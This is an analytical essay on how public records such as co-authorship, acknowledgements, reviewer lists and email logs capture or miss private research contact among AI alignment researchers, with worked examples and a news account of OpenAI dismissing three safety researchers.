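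Suppose 500 researchers have 2,500 ties. The researchers include a company team of 32 people who all discuss research with one another, making 496 ties, and who each talk to two outsiders. The table compares losing 496 ties at random with losing the team's workspace.

| | Complete | Scattered ties missing | Workspace missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Mean degree in the team | 33 | 26 | 2 |
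| Mean degree of everyone else | 8.4 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The map with scattered losses and the map without the workspace give the same density. The first still shows the team as the best-connected part of the field, while the second makes it look like the most isolated.

Simulations also suggest that it matters who is missing. Smith and Moody (2013), in *Structural effects of network sampling coverage I*, removed people at random from 12 real networks. Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017), in *Network sampling coverage II*, made central people more or less likely to go missing, and found more bias when more of the central people were missing. Distances between people and the size of the largest group that stays connected after losing any one member were affected more than measures based on groups of three. If the best-connected alignment researchers move to companies that publish little, a public map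 would be missing the people whose absence causes more bias. But these simulations removed people entirely, whereas the staff in the example remain on the map without most of their ties.

Hsieh, Ko and colleagues (2018) reach a compatible result by mathematics and simulation in *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks*. Bias depends on how much of a population is sampled and, in a complicated way, on which groups are more likely to be missing. So knowing that a map covers 70 percent of alignment researchers would not be enough to correct its bias.

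The closest match to private channels is *In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025), a study of criminal and terrorist networks. It treats the gaps in the data as a second network, in which two people are linked if the analyst could not observe whether they have a tie. In the simplest model, every pair is equally likely to be unobserved. More realistic models allow some people to be harder to observe than others, or make a gap between two people more likely when one of them already has gaps with others. They can also represent a secretive subgroup whose ties to one another are all unobserved together, much like the company team.

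Januar and colleagues applied statistical models to six real covert networks and found that different patterns of missing data could produce drastically different network statistics. A better model made the calculations more likely to reach a solution but did not noticeably reduce bias in the estimates. They assumed a complete list of members throughout and call the problem of missing people "intractable".

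They also warn against recording an unobserved pair as a pair without a tie, which some network software does by default. A co-authorship map does the same whenever two people have no joint paper. In the company team example, an analyst who knows the 32 names could mark their 496 pairs as unknown and report a density between 1.6 and 2.0 percent. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but it widens quickly as the hidden group grows, because the number of unknown pairs rises with the square of the group's size. In the earlier example, where 150 company employees did not answer the survey, the range was 1.8 to 10.8 percent.

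Better simulations can't settle which pattern of loss is real. According to *Empiricism and Theorizing in Epidemiology and Social Network Analysis*, the boundaries of networks that spread disease keep changing, researchers miss ties in unknown ways, and there is no true network to check the results against. Many researchers have turned to simulated networks, whose ties they know because they created them. A simulation can show what would happen if a company's internal ties were missing from a map of the alignment field, but not how many such ties exist. Januar and colleagues think that finding out which patterns occur in covert groups would take something closer to ethnography, in which researchers spend time with the people they study.

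### Several densities instead of one

An analyst could accept much of this view and still publish several densities, each with a stated boundary and definition of a tie. "Of all pairs among these 200 named researchers, 3 percent commented on each other's drafts in 2026" is a meaningful claim, and someone else could repeat the measurement. If a conclusion holds under every reasonable boundary, the analyst doesn't need to decide which boundary is right.

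Kossinets proposes a practical check on where a study draws its network boundary. After mapping an organisation, researchers follow its members' ties outward through other settings and recompute the measures. If the number of components, path length and clustering barely change, the boundary was probably adequate. Kossinets concedes that such a two-stage study is not always feasible.

This seems a good answer to the argument about definitions, and it shows that "almost meaningless" is too strong for alignment. It is a much weaker answer to the argument about hidden channels. Five densities calculated from the same public records all omit the same Slack workspace, so their agreement is no evidence that the workspace doesn't matter.

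Comparisons over time may avoid that problem. If public records show 40 percent of real ties every year, and no false ones, a 50 percent rise in recorded ties means a 50 percent rise in real ones. The analyst can make this comparison without knowing the rate, as long as it stays the same. If the field's membership changes, the analyst should compare mean degree instead of density, since density tends to fall as a field grows.

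With false ties, the comparison still shows the direction of a change in density but can badly misstate its size. Suppose real density doubles from 1 to 2 percent while the detection rate stays at 0.4 and the false-tie rate stays at 0.5 percent. Recorded density rises from 0.9 to 1.3 percent, an increase of 44 percent instead of 100.

### When discussion moves from public to private

The detection rate is least likely to stay constant when researchers are changing how they communicate. A researcher who leaves a university for an AI company may start writing internal memos instead of papers, and a forum discussion may move to a private workspace after an unpleasant argument. The table shows how such changes could affect a record of 500 researchers, again assuming no false ties.

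| Change between two years | Real ties | Detection rate | Recorded ties | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More contact through the same channels | 2,500 to 3,750 | 0.40 in both years | 1,000 to 1,500 | Up 50% |
| Same contact, more of it private | 2,500 in both years | 0.40 to 0.25 | 1,000 to 625 | Down 37.5% |
| More contact, more of it private | 2,500 to 4,000 | 0.40 to 0.25 | 1,000 in both years | None |

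In the last row, real ties rise by 60 percent but the public record shows no change. This could easily happen in alignment, because companies that hire safety researchers bring them into daily contact and also restrict what they publish.

The number of AI alignment preprints once seemed to fall because searches were finding a smaller share of them. The apparent drop disappeared when Kirchner and colleagues searched more thoroughly, but a more thorough search cannot recover private messages.

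The apparent shape of the field can change too. Suppose C, D and E from the seven-person example write their shared document in public one year and in private the next. On the public map, the field would then seem to split into two unconnected groups. An observer might suspect a quarrel, even though the people involved still work together every week.

An analyst can report how far the detection rate, the share of real ties that appear in public records, would have to fall to overturn a finding. If recorded ties fall by 37.5 percent, real ties have fallen only if the detection rate stayed above 62.5 percent of its earlier value. The analyst could check this with a small survey, asking the same researchers each year whom they talk to and looking for those ties in public records. With about 200 named ties a year, a fall in the detection rate from 0.40 to 0.25 would be about three times the standard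 error, or somewhat less if many of the ties involve the same people.

The survey would work only if people kept answering it after they stopped communicating in public, and researchers who join a company may stop answering too. The detection rate could then stay at 0.40 among those who still answer while it falls across the field, and the public record would wrongly appear to be as complete as before.

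## Which public traces track private contact between alignment researchers?

An analyst who can't get enough people to answer a survey every year must rely on public traces of private contact. Statisticians who estimate missing ties need several traces whose errors they understand, while sceptics doubt that any trace tracks private contact closely enough. A good trace would appear for most pairs who talk in private and few who don't, and would include people whom co-authorship misses. No one seems to have checked any trace against alignment researchers' private contacts, so nearly all the measurements below come from other fields.

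### Thank-you notes

Of the public traces, acknowledgements come closest to showing who commented on private drafts, because authors write them to credit those people. Petrovich used them to map analytic philosophers, and in finance, counting them raised the number of recorded ties about tenfold.

The acknowledgements in eleven papers on alignment and neighbouring topics, dated between May 2025 and November 2026, together thank about 175 people by name. These papers are illustrations, not a sample. *Expert Survey* (2025) thanks 19 people for insights and feedback, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) thanks six for comments, which could mean one email or a year of discussion. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) is more specific. It names three people whose feedback improved the drafts and mentions "extended written correspondence"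 with Chris Olah of Anthropic, a kind of contact that rarely leaves any other public record.

Three of the papers show how many ties an acknowledgements note can add to those from co-authorship. *Against Coercion* (2026) has one author, who thanks eight people, so the note adds eight ties and co-authorship adds none. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the contributions of two people and thanks 36 others, so the note adds as many as 72 ties to the one between the two contributors. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) list eight contributors, who make 28 pairs. They thank three people, one of whom is also a contributor, so the note adds at most 16 ties.

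The true numbers are probably lower, because it is seldom clear from an acknowledgement which author had the contact. Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, and thank Mary Phuong for clarifying its main claim before their project started. If only one of them contacted her, linking her to all eight contributors would create seven false ties.

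Acknowledgements also thank people for things other than research. *Value Probes* (2026) thanks 12 people by name. Two shared ideas or experience from related work, six helped with the text, graphs or title, and two of the other four brought ice cream and boba. Software that extracts names would count all 12 alike. The paper also thanks, without naming them, all the fellows in Anthropic's training programme, with whom the author spent almost half a year working, eating and chatting. That may be the closest contact mentioned in the acknowledgements. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise thanks many unnamed colleagues for presentations and discussions.

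Only eleven people appear in two of the notes. Five of them helped with both *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which thanks colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic. So outsiders' notes do sometimes name staff of a leading lab. Matching names takes care, because "Josh Batson" and "Joshua Batson" are surely the same person, but "Michael Byun" and "Michael Jae Byun" could be two people.

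Names missing from a post's acknowledgements can sometimes suggest that its authors lack private contacts. One reader of a forum post on AI strategy had heard that people at OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, were discussing strategy in private Google Docs. The reader guessed from the post's acknowledgements that its authors were not "plugged in" to those discussions. One of the authors agreed, adding that the other two were much better connected. Co-authors can therefore differ a great deal in their private contacts, which a shared acknowledgements note hides. One correct guess also doesn't establish how reliably missing names reveal a lack of contact.

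### Reviewer lists and workshops

Long reports often name the people who commented on a draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 71 "informal reviewers". Each presumably sent comments to the writing team, so the list is decent evidence of 71 links to that team, though it doesn't show which team members each reviewer dealt with. It is very poor evidence of links within the 2,485 possible pairs of reviewers, because two people can review the same report without knowing that the other is reviewing it.

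Reviewer lists also reach beyond alignment. This one includes the economist David Autor, and only five of its 71 names appear in the eleven thank-you notes. An analyst who added everyone on it to a map of alignment researchers would be extending the map beyond the field as well as adding ties. A shorter list can be more informative. *From AGI to ASI* singles out two people, Nenad Tomašev and Seb Krier, for reviewing the draft, so an analyst can define a tie clearly.

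Workshop attendance reflects conversations in corridors and over meals, but it doesn't show which participants talked to each other. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, thanks at least 28 participants by name, from organisations as different as NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation and the US AI Safety Institute. Twenty-eight people make 378 pairs. If each participant discussed research with six others, only 84 pairs would have talked, and counting every pair as a tie would be wrong for more than three-quarters of them.

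Attendance at smaller events probably tracks private contact better, but these events are less likely to publish a list of attendees. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) began at a retreat that the company Imbue paid for. Its acknowledgements list 44 people who gave feedback, drawn from "several overlapping groups" that include safety and interpretability researchers, but don't identify who attended the retreat. Nobody seems to have measured how many participants in an alignment workshop go on to talk to each other, though an organiser could easily find out by asking them a month later.

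### Offices, training programmes and job moves

People who share an office have conversations that no one writes down. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) credits conversations with residents of the tenth floor of Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers. It names 16 of these residents among the 30 people it thanks, so a list of everyone on that floor would have included just over half of those thanked. The list would have missed outside readers such as Ilya Sutskever and the weekly interpretability meeting at Stanford where the project got feedback.

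A staff list would have done slightly better for *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, which names 17 people who appear to be Anthropic colleagues and nine outsiders. But both papers are favourable cases, since their authors wrote at length about the help they got from people nearby. A list of residents or staff also doesn't show who talks to whom. If 100 people in an office each discuss research with 10 others there, only 500 of the 4,950 possible pairs talk about research, so assuming that every pair does would be wrong about nine times in ten. Counting only pairs on the same team would reduce the errors, but companies seldom publish team lists.

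Training programmes pair a newcomer with a mentor, and the two almost certainly talk, usually about one project over several months, so mentor–fellow pairs have a low false-tie rate. A reader of *What holds AI safety together?* pointed out that the main fellowships keep up-to-date lists of the papers they contributed to, which makes the pairs fairly easy to collect. However, most of these pairs will already be in a co-authorship network. Programme records would mainly add pairs whose project produced no paper, and the programme may not list those projects.

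Records of mentor–fellow pairs also miss contact between fellows, which the note in *Value Probes* suggests can be intense. The two papers with links to Constellation, *Value Probes* and *Shaping capabilities*, both had support from the Anthropic Fellows Program, and both thank Christina Lu, Avery Griffin and Ethan Perez. Office records, fellowship records and thank-you notes therefore capture some of the same contacts. An analyst who treated them as independent would mistake their large overlap for evidence that few ties were missing.

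When someone changes jobs, former colleagues often stay in touch, and new ones may have been friends already. Rottenkolber and colleagues found that scholars tend to make their first move to places where they have direct or indirect co-authors, but their other findings limit what a move can reveal. If a scholar had only a personal link to an institution, or only a link through their own institution's collaboration with it, the chance of moving there rose noticeably only when the link was among the strongest fifth. When scholars moved abroad, they most often followed neither kind of link.

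Two recent moves in alignment show that a job change can add little to the evidence of contact that co-authorship already provides. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring AI systems' written reasoning, with co-authors from OpenAI, and later joined the company, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An analyst could already see their ties to those co-authors from the paper. Recording the move would add hundreds of possible colleagues without indicating which ones the two spoke to.

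### Similar work without joint papers

Two researchers who write about the same narrow problem may be talking to each other. In *Beyond coauthorship*, Choi (2026) tested a related idea on 120,323 transport research papers. Choi used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for papers on similar topics, and combined these lists with information on concepts and journals to build a profile of each author.

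Choi used only papers published up to 2019 to pick the 20 authors most similar to each author, then kept those at least three steps away in the co-authorship network, meaning the two had no joint paper and no shared co-author. Choi calls these pairs phantom collaborators and checked how many wrote a paper together between 2020 and 2025.

| How Choi chose the pairs | Pairs | Later wrote together | Share |
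|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar work | 433,988 | 638 | 0.147% |
| At random | 554,260 | 25 | 0.005% |
| At random, favouring prolific authors | 554,260 | 49 | 0.009% |
| At random, from authors with a journal in common | 554,260 | 41 | 0.007% |

Pairs of similar authors were 16 to 33 times as likely to become co-authors as the comparison pairs. Among the similar pairs, 0.47 percent of the most similar tenth wrote together, compared with 0.007 percent of the least similar tenth. Having a journal in common predicted co-authorship only slightly better than chance.

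But more than 99.8 percent of the similar pairs did not write together in those six years. Some of them may have been talking all along, and Choi's data can't show how many. The test also uses similarity in 2019 to predict later collaboration. If similar authors collaborate because they meet later, their similarity in 2019 suggests they would have had something to discuss, but it isn't evidence that they were already discussing it. When Choi also included pairs who shared a co-author, the share of pairs who went on to write together almost doubled to 0.28 percent, which suggests that the social connection matters separately from the topic.

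Overall, topics and social circles matched poorly. Choi's software sorted the authors into 23 groups by topic and 172 by co-authorship, and the agreement between the two groupings was 0.23 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For example, pavement researchers in North America, Europe, China and the Middle East study much the same things but seldom write together.

Text comparison can also miss real ties, as Choi's own career shows. In 2019 Choi was a doctoral student with two papers on connected vehicles, and Lijun Sun, who worked on urban mobility data, ranked 4,147th among the authors most similar to Choi. Choi joined Sun's lab in 2022, and their first joint paper came out in 2024. A record of job moves would have shown the tie two years before co-authorship did. Choi notes that text comparison cannot detect hiring, funding or conversations at conferences.

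Similarity in writing predicts contact least well for researchers with short publication records, and alignment probably has many such newcomers. Alignment researchers also read the same forum, which may make their writing similar even when they have little contact.

### Inferring ties from the spread of ideas

The timing of researchers' ideas might reveal more about private contact than the similarity of those ideas. If one researcher repeatedly takes up new ideas soon after a colleague does, the colleague may be passing them on. In *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence*, Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause (2010) developed a method for inferring links between people or websites from the dates when each took up an idea.

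The analyst records when each person first used each of many ideas, then assumes that each person got a given idea from a single source who already had it. A source is less likely the longer the gap between the source's first use of the idea and the person's. In the simplest version, the likelihood falls as e^(−gap/α), where α sets how quickly ideas usually pass on.

Suppose C uses a new phrase two days after A and ten days after B, and α is five days. The likelihoods are in the ratio of 0.67 to 0.14, so A is about five times as likely as B to be the source. One phrase is weak evidence, but if three phrases show the same gaps, the odds that A rather than B was the source of all three are about 120 to one.

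There are too many possible networks to test them all, so the program starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the network's fit to the dates. It stops when further links add little. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues proved that this method achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible score, and in practice it came much closer to the best.

On simulated networks of 1,024 members, the program recovered about 90 percent or more of the links when nearly every link had carried at least one idea. When only half the links had carried anything, it recovered 31 to 39 percent. It did worse on real data. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues took 500 news sites and blogs with 4,000 hyperlinks between them, and tried to recover those hyperlinks from the dates on which each site first used certain phrases. Of 4,000 guesses, 28 percent were correct. Random guessing would have got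 1.6 percent right, so the dates were informative. Using the dates of posts that linked to one another raised the share to 44 percent.

The first obstacle for alignment is the amount of data needed. In favourable simulations, the program needed about two transmissions per tie. At that rate, a field with 2,500 ties would require about 5,000 dated cases in which one researcher picked up an idea from another. The program would also miss any tie that never carried a publicly visible idea. Publication dates are a poor guide to when people learned something. A researcher who hears an idea at dinner in January and publishes in June will seem to have learned it from someone who heard it in March and posted the next day.

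A deeper problem is that people who share a source can appear to be in contact. If A reads new papers on the day they appear and C reads them at the weekend, C will follow A by a few days on one idea after another, even if they have never spoken. Myers, Zhu and Leskovec (2012), in *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks*, studied a complete month of Twitter and attributed 29 percent of the information volume to sources outside the network. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues allow for such sources by giving every person a small chance of getting an idea from elsewhere. That helps when outside information reaches people more or less at random, but a regular delay like C's is indistinguishable from a tie.

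The method also fails when two people reach the same answer independently, which may happen within weeks if they face the same problem with the same tools. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that without strong assumptions, observers generally can't tell whether connected people influence each other or were already alike, even when the ties are known. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds shared surroundings as another explanation, since connected people are often exposed to the same things, such as a seminar at their office. An analyst of alignment research would have less information than either paper assumes, because the ties are what the analyst is trying to find.

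Distinctive wording that appears in two texts before it appears in any public source is better evidence, since it rules out a published paper as the common origin. It could still come from a private document that both authors read. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, as Hindustan Times reports. Anyone who compared the two texts would have been right to suspect contact, but could not have told from them whether Balesni knew Greenblatt or someone in the channel had just opened the link.

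### Reasons to hide or display contact

Authors have some choice about which contacts they reveal. Someone who hopes for a job or a grant has a reason to thank well-known people for small favours, though no one seems to have measured how often this happens in alignment. People who comment on a paper may worry that being thanked will look like endorsement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* states that the people it thanks do not necessarily agree with it, which might make some of them more willing to be named.

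AI systems now give some of the feedback that authors once got only from colleagues. *Against Coercion* thanks Gemini and Claude for "sustained, critical dialogue" alongside its eight human readers, and *From AGI to ASI* reports using language models for simulated reviews. An analyst has to remove the models from the acknowledgments before counting contacts. It is unclear whether authors who use them consult fewer people.

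Employers can do more than authors to hide contact. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, much the same access to its systems and offices as employees have. It told its own staff to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. With a rule like that, employees know which conversations are safe. At OpenAI, a dispute over the limits on sharing information ended in three dismissals.

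OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, the news site The Information had published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI had opened an investigation into a suspected leak. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats used disappearing messages. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the article.

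Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many of the company's researchers already worked productively with outside safety groups. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled.

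The researchers reject this account and say they never shared confidential information with outsiders. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He wrote that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI systems' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes both posts. Balesni also says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year before, and that she opened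 the message in question by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which side is right. The dispute is still useful for mapping the field because it describes private channels in unusual detail. Korbak and Greenblatt talked both on OpenAI's internal Slack, which only the company can search, and on Signal, where messages may no longer exist. Some of the contact around the dismissed researchers left a public trace. In July, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) thanked Balesni for "many helpful discussions throughout the project". Disputes are a biased source, however, since they expose only contacts that a company objected to. The same was true in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak and he replied that he had shared a harmless brainstorming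 document with three outside researchers.

It is not yet clear how the dismissals will affect recorded ties. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, some staff may stop talking to outsiders, while others may keep talking but ask authors to leave their names out. Either way, acknowledgements would name fewer OpenAI employees, so a drop in names would not show whether contact had fallen. The drop would also appear late, because papers published this winter thank people for help they gave last summer. Formal agreements with outside assessors could instead increase recorded ties by adding contacts that both organisations are happy to announce.

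Clear rules on outside contact might improve the record as well as the conversations. The dismissed researchers' letter asks OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that the limits are clear. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the quality of those rules a key early test. Staff who know that a conversation is allowed have less reason to keep their names out of a thank-you note, though that too is a guess.

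The table ranks the traces by how well they are likely to reveal private contact that co-authorship misses. The ranking is a judgement, because every trace's detection and false-tie rates among alignment researchers are unknown.

| Rank | Trace | Private contact it reflects | What it mostly misses | Main source of false ties | Measurements so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thank-you notes that describe the help | Draft comments, letters, conversation | Unpublished work, unnamed groups | Tying every author to everyone thanked | Large studies in other fields |
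| 2 | Reviewer lists, counting only links to the writing team | Comments on long drafts | Contact among reviewers | Reviewers who dealt with one writer | None found |
| 3 | Mentor–fellow pairs | Regular project meetings | Contact between fellows | Few | None found; most pairs probably co-author anyway |
| 4 | Same team or small office | Whiteboards, meals, internal chat | Outside readers | Colleagues who never discuss research | None found |
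| 5 | Same workshop | Corridor and dinner conversation | People who don't travel, unlisted events | Participants who never meet | None found |
| 6 | Job moves | Referrals, contact with former colleagues | People who stay put | Large employers | First moves in academia, by Rottenkolber and colleagues |
| 7 | Timing of ideas and shared wording | Ideas passed on before publication | Ties that carry no visible idea | Common sources, independent discovery | 28 to 44 percent of links correct on websites, by Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues |
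| 8 | Similar work | Shared interests that may lead to contact | Newcomers, contact across topics | People who work on the same problem separately | 0.15 percent of similar pairs later wrote together, by Choi |

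## Do private messages connect the same people as public records?

An analyst with access to researchers' private messages could check every trace in that ranking against them. The result would depend on which pairs exchange the messages. Suppose eight people write papers in two groups of four, and each person has co-authored with everyone else in their own group and nobody in the other. The eight also exchange 240 private messages a month. In one version, all the messages go between co-authors. In the other, the eight form four pairs, each with one person from each group, and all the messages go between the two people in a pair.

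| Measure | Papers only | Papers, plus messages between co-authors | Papers, plus messages between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Density | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Largest component | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Clustering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The public map misses no ties in the first version, but in the second it shows two separate groups where there is one connected field. We can't tell from the volume of messages which version is closer to the truth. Suppose 236 of the 240 messages go between co-authors and each of the four cross-group pairs exchanges one. More than 98 percent of private messages then go between people with public ties, but the full network is still the one in the last column if a single message counts as a tie.

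Nobody seems to have published a comparison of alignment researchers' private messages with public records. In other settings, researchers who obtained email logs have mostly compared them with surveys, so the evidence on public records is indirect.

### Co-authors and acquaintances at one research centre

Pepe's study is the closest comparison, although it used a survey instead of messages. It covered a centre that developed sensor networks and drew its members from five Californian universities. The centre's 608 papers had 391 authors, and Pepe asked nearly all of them to pick out, from a list with photographs, anyone they had met in person and would greet. About half answered.

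The papers showed 1,747 ties and the survey showed 4,805, with 1,134 in both, so co-authorship detected 24 percent of acquaintances. But when respondents said how often they were in touch with the people they had picked, 49 percent of the answers were "rarely or never" and only 18 percent were at least once a month. Many of the ties missing from the papers may have carried no research discussion.

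Pepe classed the people in the other 613 co-author ties, more than a third of the total, as not acquainted. Non-response could explain most of these ties. Neither person answered in about a quarter of all pairs, which would account for about 450 co-author ties if non-response was random.

The co-authorship and acquaintance networks had similar shapes, with clustering of 0.30 and 0.36 and mean path lengths of 2.95 and 2.43, respectively. In one group of 11 co-authors, nine also belonged to the same circle of acquaintances, so the co-authorship data identified the group well. But the data exaggerated the group's isolation, much as co-authorship alone does in finance. Only three of the co-authors had written with anyone outside the group, which was much better connected socially to the rest of the centre.

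Pepe's dissertation, *Structure and Evolution of Scientific Collaboration Networks in a Modern Research Collaboratory* (2010), also mapped communication on the centre's mailing lists, which are less private than email between two people. Studies of open-source software developers often use mailing lists too, because many projects archive them publicly, but the archives don't include developers' private messages.

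### Email logs and the contacts people report

The number of messages that counts as a tie affects how much more contact an email log shows than a survey. Wuchty and Uzzi (2011), in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps*, obtained almost 1.5 million internal emails that 1,052 managers at a consulting company sent over six months. All 31 managers in one regional office also named up to nine contacts each from a list of everyone in the company. They averaged 4.8 contacts, or about 74 ties among the office's 465 pairs, a density of 0.16.

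Wuchty and Uzzi tried several rules for turning emails into ties. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rates they report.

| Rule for a tie | Reported ties it finds | Unreported pairs it also counts | Density by email | Share of email ties that people reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one message each way | 97% | 69% | 0.73 | 21% |
| At least 30 messages, five of them reciprocated | 84% | 23% | 0.33 | 41% |
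| Volume relative to each person's busiest contact | 75% | 12% | 0.22 | 54% |

The same 31 people therefore have a density anywhere from 0.16 to 0.73, depending on the rule for counting ties. The unreported pairs may still be real ties, since two managers who swapped a few emails did communicate, even if neither thinks of the other as a contact. An analyst studying alignment researchers this way would need to choose the rule before seeing the data, because the choice could change the result so much.

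Quintane and Kleinbaum, in *Matter Over Mind?* (2011), ran a similar comparison at a childcare agency in the New York area. Twenty-three of the 31 head-office staff completed a survey that asked them to name up to ten people they worked with. The researchers compared the answers with three months of email, leaving out messages to more than four people. A single email counted as a link from sender to recipient.

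Density was 0.33 by email and 0.21 by survey, and the correlation between the two networks was 0.35. Those figures imply about 168 email links and 106 survey links, with 69 in common. The shared links make up about 65 percent of the survey links but only 41 percent of the email links. Some of the links found only in the survey may join colleagues who talk in person instead of emailing.

When Quintane and Kleinbaum required two emails for a link, the density of the email network fell to 0.22, almost the same as that of the survey network. The two networks still matched only moderately.

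The survey and email records differed systematically. Other things being equal, the number of survey nominations staff received about doubled with each step up the agency's four-level hierarchy, but seniority made no significant difference to how many people emailed them. Respondents also overstated their links to long-serving and nearby colleagues and understated links to distant ones. An alignment researcher might similarly name a famous scientist after two short conversations and forget a junior colleague elsewhere who comments on every draft.

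### What people remember about their contacts

Studies from the late 1970s and early 1980s also found poor agreement of this kind. Russell Bernard, Peter Killworth and Lee Sailer compared people's recollections with records of their contact in groups that included 58 residents of a fraternity house, 44 amateur radio operators and 40 employees of a research firm. For four of the groups, Quintane and Kleinbaum calculated correlations of 0.29 to 0.46 between recalled and recorded contact. Bernard and colleagues concluded that people "do not know, with any acceptable accuracy, with whom they communicate".

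Later work was more favourable to surveys. In 1987 Linton Freeman, Kimball Romney and Sue Freeman studied the participants in a semester-long academic seminar and found that people's errors were biased towards the long-term pattern of attendance. People tend to remember regular attendees as present at a session they missed, and to forget visitors who came once. They are bad at reporting last week's contacts but much better at reporting lasting ones.

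A survey of alignment researchers should ask whom they regularly discuss research with, rather than whom they talked to last week. The answers would probably give a fair picture of working relationships. They would capture brief contacts between distant groups less well, and co-authorship records also tend to miss these contacts. An analyst who used the overlap between the survey and co-authorship records to estimate the total number of ties would therefore get too low a number.

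A list of names helps people remember, but it can contain only researchers the analyst already knows about. It may also discourage people from answering. The childcare agency's survey had no list because the project's sponsor feared that fewer staff would respond. Another option is to ask respondents to search their own sent messages before answering, so that nobody else has to read them.

### Time changes the network in a log

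Message logs have dates, which surveys mostly lack, but the analyst must decide how long a tie lasts after the latest message. Kossinets and Watts, in *Empirical Analysis of an Evolving Social Network* (2006), studied 14.6 million emails among 43,553 students, faculty and staff at a large university over 355 days. They counted a tie if each person had written to the other within the past 60 days. When they tried 30 and 90 days instead, mean degree changed a good deal, but clustering hardly changed. A log of alignment researchers' messages might therefore give a more robust estimate of clustering than of density.

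Kossinets and Watts also recorded which students took classes together. Sharing a class made a first exchange about 140 times as likely among students with no mutual contact, and about three times as likely among those who already had one. Among students who didn't share a class, those with a mutual contact were about 30 times as likely to start writing to each other as those one step further apart.

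This is some evidence that private ties form close to circles an outsider could identify, since a class list resembles a workshop's list of participants. It doesn't show that few ties connect distant circles. A large university has far more distant pairs of people than close ones, so even a tiny chance of a tie per pair can produce many ties.

The ties that bridged separate circles often stopped doing so as the network around them changed. In *Long-Term Evolution of Email Networks*, Godoy-Lorite, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2016) followed more than 1,000 people in one organisation for four years and also found that individual ties changed unpredictably while the overall statistics followed regular patterns. A 2024 log of alignment researchers' messages might still give a reasonable average for 2026, but it would be a poor guide to who connects the field now.

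Combining messages from a long period can also create routes that never existed. Howison, Wiggins and Crowston (2011) discuss this problem in a review of research on digital records. Suppose B writes to C in January and A writes to B in June. A map of the whole year shows a route from A to C through B, but B's January message could not have passed on anything A wrote in June.

The largest workplace study here, *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2022), used data on the emails, instant messages, calls and meetings of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States. It compared people who already worked from home before March 2020 with people who had to start then, to separate the effect of remote work from other effects of the pandemic. Remote work cut the share of collaboration time that employees spent with contacts in other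 groups by about 25 percent of its earlier level. Connections within groups also increased.

Yang and colleagues did not compare the messages with any public record, but joint papers or patents would surely have taken months or years to show such a change.

They found that remote work increased email and instant messaging. Some of those messages presumably replaced conversations in corridors, so an analyst who had only the messages could have concluded that colleagues were in closer contact when they had just moved some of their conversations into writing. Message logs could mislead in the same way if a shared office for alignment researchers closed.

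### Emails made public by a lawsuit

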